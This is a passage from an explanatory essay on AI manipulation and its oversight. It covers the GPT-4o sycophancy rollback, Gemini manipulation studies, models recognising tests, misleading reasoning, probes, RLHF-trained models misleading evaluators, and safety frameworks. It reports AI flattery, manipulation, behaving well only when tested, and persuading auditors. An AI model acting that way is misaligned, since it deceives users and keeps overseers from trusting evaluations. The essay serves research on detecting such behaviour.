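OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company then promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release on the basis of testers' judgement, even if the metrics looked good.

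OpenAI noticed the problem within days, which is somewhat reassuring, but the flattery was crude and visible to a great many people at once. If the update had flattered only one user in 50, and only on subjects they felt strongly about, the company might have heard few complaints and seen slightly better ratings.

### Nine studies of Gemini

Google DeepMind has tested whether its Gemini 3 Pro model can manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. People gave their opinion on a policy, divided imaginary money between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards that mostly favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which secretly tried to steer them towards one option.

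The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with half of the people who talked to it. They gave it the same secret goal with the other half, but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The percentages in this table are calculated from the published counts. A view "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least halfway to full agreement, and "switched" if someone who had leaned the other way changed sides.

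| Outcome | Read cards | Gemini with a secret goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The paper reports these differences as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The largest ratio was in finance, where the odds that a person's view strengthened were 4.8 times as high after talking to the manipulative version as after reading the cards. In health, most differences were small, and the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually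 convincing.

Gemini also influenced people's behaviour in some of the studies. In the finance studies, 62 per cent of people who talked to the manipulative version staked part of a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. People in the policy studies became more willing to sign a petition, but the increase in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini had no clear effect on behaviour in the health studies.

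Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how much people change as a result (its efficacy). They had another AI look for eight tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the secret goal. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy by similar amounts. People tended to change less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used more tactics on people who resisted.

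A developer therefore can't estimate how much a model influences people by counting its manipulative replies. All eight tactics are also things a speaker does with words. Maria's feed could choose a year's worth of true videos about burglary without using any of these tactics, and still get a perfect score.

The people who read cards had no conversation, so the studies can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of ordinary discussion. Adding a third version of Gemini that argued openly for the same option would help. The tactics were also hard to spot. The AI judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent of the time on difficult ones, where experts and ordinary people also disagreed with each other.

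Results also differed between topics and countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. So a company that tested a feed only on American investors would learn little about its effect on Indian voters.

### Why the tests stay short and mild

Participants in these studies could lose a few dollars at most, and the funds, supplements and charities were all fictional. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it. An ethics committee supervised the work. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in such an experiment would be indefensible.

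A realistic test of what happened to Maria would require researchers to make people watch more than they wanted to, frighten them over several months and see whether some stopped seeing their friends. No ethics committee should approve that. Participants would also have to consent, and if they knew what the study was about, they would watch the videos differently. Researchers therefore measure small changes after short conversations and have to guess how these relate to large changes over a year. They could overestimate the long-term effect if most people stop responding after a week, or underestimate it if a few people change far more than anyone in a short study.

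Researchers can run harsher tests on simulated people, since nobody gets hurt, but simulated people may not respond like real ones. When Google DeepMind's researchers replaced human participants with language models, the share of Gemini's replies that used manipulative tactics rose from 30 to 64 per cent when it was instructed to manipulate, and from 9 to 22 per cent when it wasn't. The researchers think the share probably rose because simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

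A holdout group, made up of people who don't get a suspicious feature, is much easier to justify, but it can only measure harm from a product people already use.

### Recognising a test

Another problem is that a more capable system may behave well in tests only because it recognises them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing.

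Suppose a system manipulates people at some fixed rate, but only in conversations that it takes to be real. It recognises a share $s$ of tests, and mistakes a share $f$ of real conversations for tests. Then

$$\frac{\text{rate seen in tests}}{\text{rate in real use}} = \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

If the system recognises 90 per cent of tests and wrongly suspects 20 per cent of real conversations, the tests show only an eighth of the true rate of manipulation. If it can't tell the two apart, it suspects both equally often and the tests are accurate. Developers can therefore improve the tests by making them more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations. A long history is harder to fake, though. A system that had talked with a woman for a year would probably notice if a test version of her forgot her sister's name.

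There is some evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it doesn't always. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the parts of its internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 says that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave up on a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results would reveal much without a lot more work.

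A system can also pass a test without recognising it, as the chatbot that exploited 2 per cent of users did.

### Reasons and internal signs

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it would be an excellent way for developers to detect manipulation if the written reasons were the real ones. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained chatbots a private space to reason in. The chatbot nearly always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by claiming that this was good for the user, although nobody had trained it to write such justifications. In some cases it considered deceiving users for their own good, but didn't mention this in its replies.

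Howe and Carroll studied this more systematically in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025). In one case, they trained a small model to recommend immediate rewards over larger, later ones, then gave it written principles that favoured waiting. It kept recommending immediate rewards and increasingly produced arguments that the principles supported them. Such reasoning could mislead a small AI model that checked it, but rarely misled a larger one.

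Written reasoning can therefore mislead an overseer even if it accurately records how the model reached its answer, because training may have biased the model towards finding reasons to do what was rewarded. Maria's sincere explanation of her vote has the same weakness.

Another possibility is to look inside the model for signs of manipulation. A common method is a probe, a simple formula that gives each internal state $h$ a score:

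$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that known examples of a behaviour score high and innocent examples score low. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues used a closely related method to find directions in two small models' internal activity that corresponded to traits such as sycophancy. Shifts along these directions helped predict how further training would change a model's behaviour.

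A probe trained on examples of crude flattery may not detect subtle manipulation, because the model's internal state may be different in the two cases. A feed might have no internal state that corresponds to manipulation. If it only predicts which video will hold Maria's attention longest, it can frighten her without representing fear, deception or even Maria as a person, and a search of its internal states for an intention to manipulate would correctly find none.

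### Misleading the evaluators

Human evaluators are also open to influence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models in the usual way, rewarding answers likely to win human approval. They gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

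The models had learned to mislead people without being asked to. For example, they supported wrong answers with more convincing arguments and wrote faulty programs that were harder to check. A probe that could detect models deliberately trained to deceive didn't reliably detect this unintended deception. Williams and colleagues cite this learned behaviour as evidence that the kind of effect they found in simulation also occurs with real people.

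Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong aims could persuade the people who audit it, though their experiments didn't test this. Auditors know they should be suspicious, and can take days rather than minutes to decide. But they depend on the system for information, especially if it does work they can't easily check. A superintelligence might give them a correct, helpful and very long explanation of why a safety test gave a false alarm.

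A company can reduce this risk by limiting how the system communicates with its evaluators. Evaluators can study its behaviour without talking to it, and two teams can reach their conclusions separately. In the debating experiments, AI lost its lead over coached human experts when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. That suggests short, slow answers might be safer for evaluators than long reports, but the experiments tested opinions about public policy, and the result may not apply to engineers deciding whether to release a product.

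### What developers commit to

The large AI companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs with their most serious risks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold, relying on the kind of studies Akbulut and colleagues describe. Those studies can show that one model is more persuasive than another, but experiments with invented supplements cannot directly establish where severe harm begins.

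OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, but dropped it from the revised version in April 2025. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk must, among other things, be measurable and severe, and its harm must be either immediate or irreversible. Slow influence on millions of people fits these criteria poorly, although its effects might be hard to reverse by the time anyone measured them.

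The revision came ten days before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it probably made no difference to the release. The old category covered a model's ability to change people's minds, and flattering everyone who asked for advice would hardly have reached its upper levels.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought the capability wasn't understood well enough to include in its commitments. It has also tried to train Claude not to manipulate people. Under the principles it published for Claude in January 2026, influence is a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or the person would be upset to learn about it. This rule is sensible for a conversation, but it depends on the model applying it honestly, and a feed that doesn't reason about its influence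 can't apply it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as a risk that developers of the most capable models must assess. It mentions influence that takes place over many exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, so OpenAI has agreed to assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks. Meta refused to sign. Developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The code also covers general-purpose models, so it might not apply to a system built only to run a feed.

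### Using AI to oversee AI

A human overseer can't watch a year of videos for every user, but an AI could. It could compare what each person saw with how their viewing changed afterwards, look for groups of people whose behaviour changed in the same way, and run thousands of trial conversations before each release.

Trained detectors already work fairly well in simple cases. Jiang and colleagues trained small models to recognise when an assistant was exploiting something a customer had told it. The best detector was right 83 per cent of the time when it saw the customer's message and the reply, while general-purpose models were right at most 62 per cent. The best detector was trained on examples from open models but worked about equally well on commercial ones. When a company had told its assistant to hide the goal, the detectors could still recognise the exploitation but were much worse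 at telling whether the company was responsible.

These detectors were weaker on vulnerabilities they hadn't seen in training, ranking an exploitative reply above an innocent one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for detectors trained on the same amount of data covering every vulnerability. They also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of other customers, perhaps because comforting someone and exploiting their distress use many of the same words.

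Even a good detector raises many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is manipulative and the detector judges 83 per cent of both manipulative and innocent replies correctly. In a million replies, it would catch 830 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and wrongly flag about 170,000 others. Nobody could investigate all of these, but the total number of flags is still useful for comparing two versions of a system. If the share of manipulative replies rose from 0.1 per cent in one version to 1 per cent in the other, the share of flagged replies would rise from 17.1 to 17.7 per cent, far more than chance would explain in a sample that large. This comparison works only if the detector has the same error rates on both versions.

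AI can also help people judge arguments they couldn't evaluate alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate, because each debater had an opponent that could point out its mistakes.

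The method assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, and that the debaters don't cooperate to mislead the judge. The stories also contained the right answers, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A debate about whether Maria's feed manipulated her would be harder to settle, because the two sides could agree on every video she watched and still disagree about what she would have believed without them.

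Using several AI overseers helps less if they share a base model and make the same mistakes. A company could reduce these shared mistakes by using models from other developers and including simple checks that involve no AI.

The company must also decide what to do with the overseer's verdicts. If it uses them to train the feed, the feed may learn to avoid whatever the overseer can recognise, as the booking chatbot did. The company can keep some overseers out of training so that their verdicts remain more informative, but someone there must then be willing to act on a bad verdict, even if people like the product and every other metric looks good.
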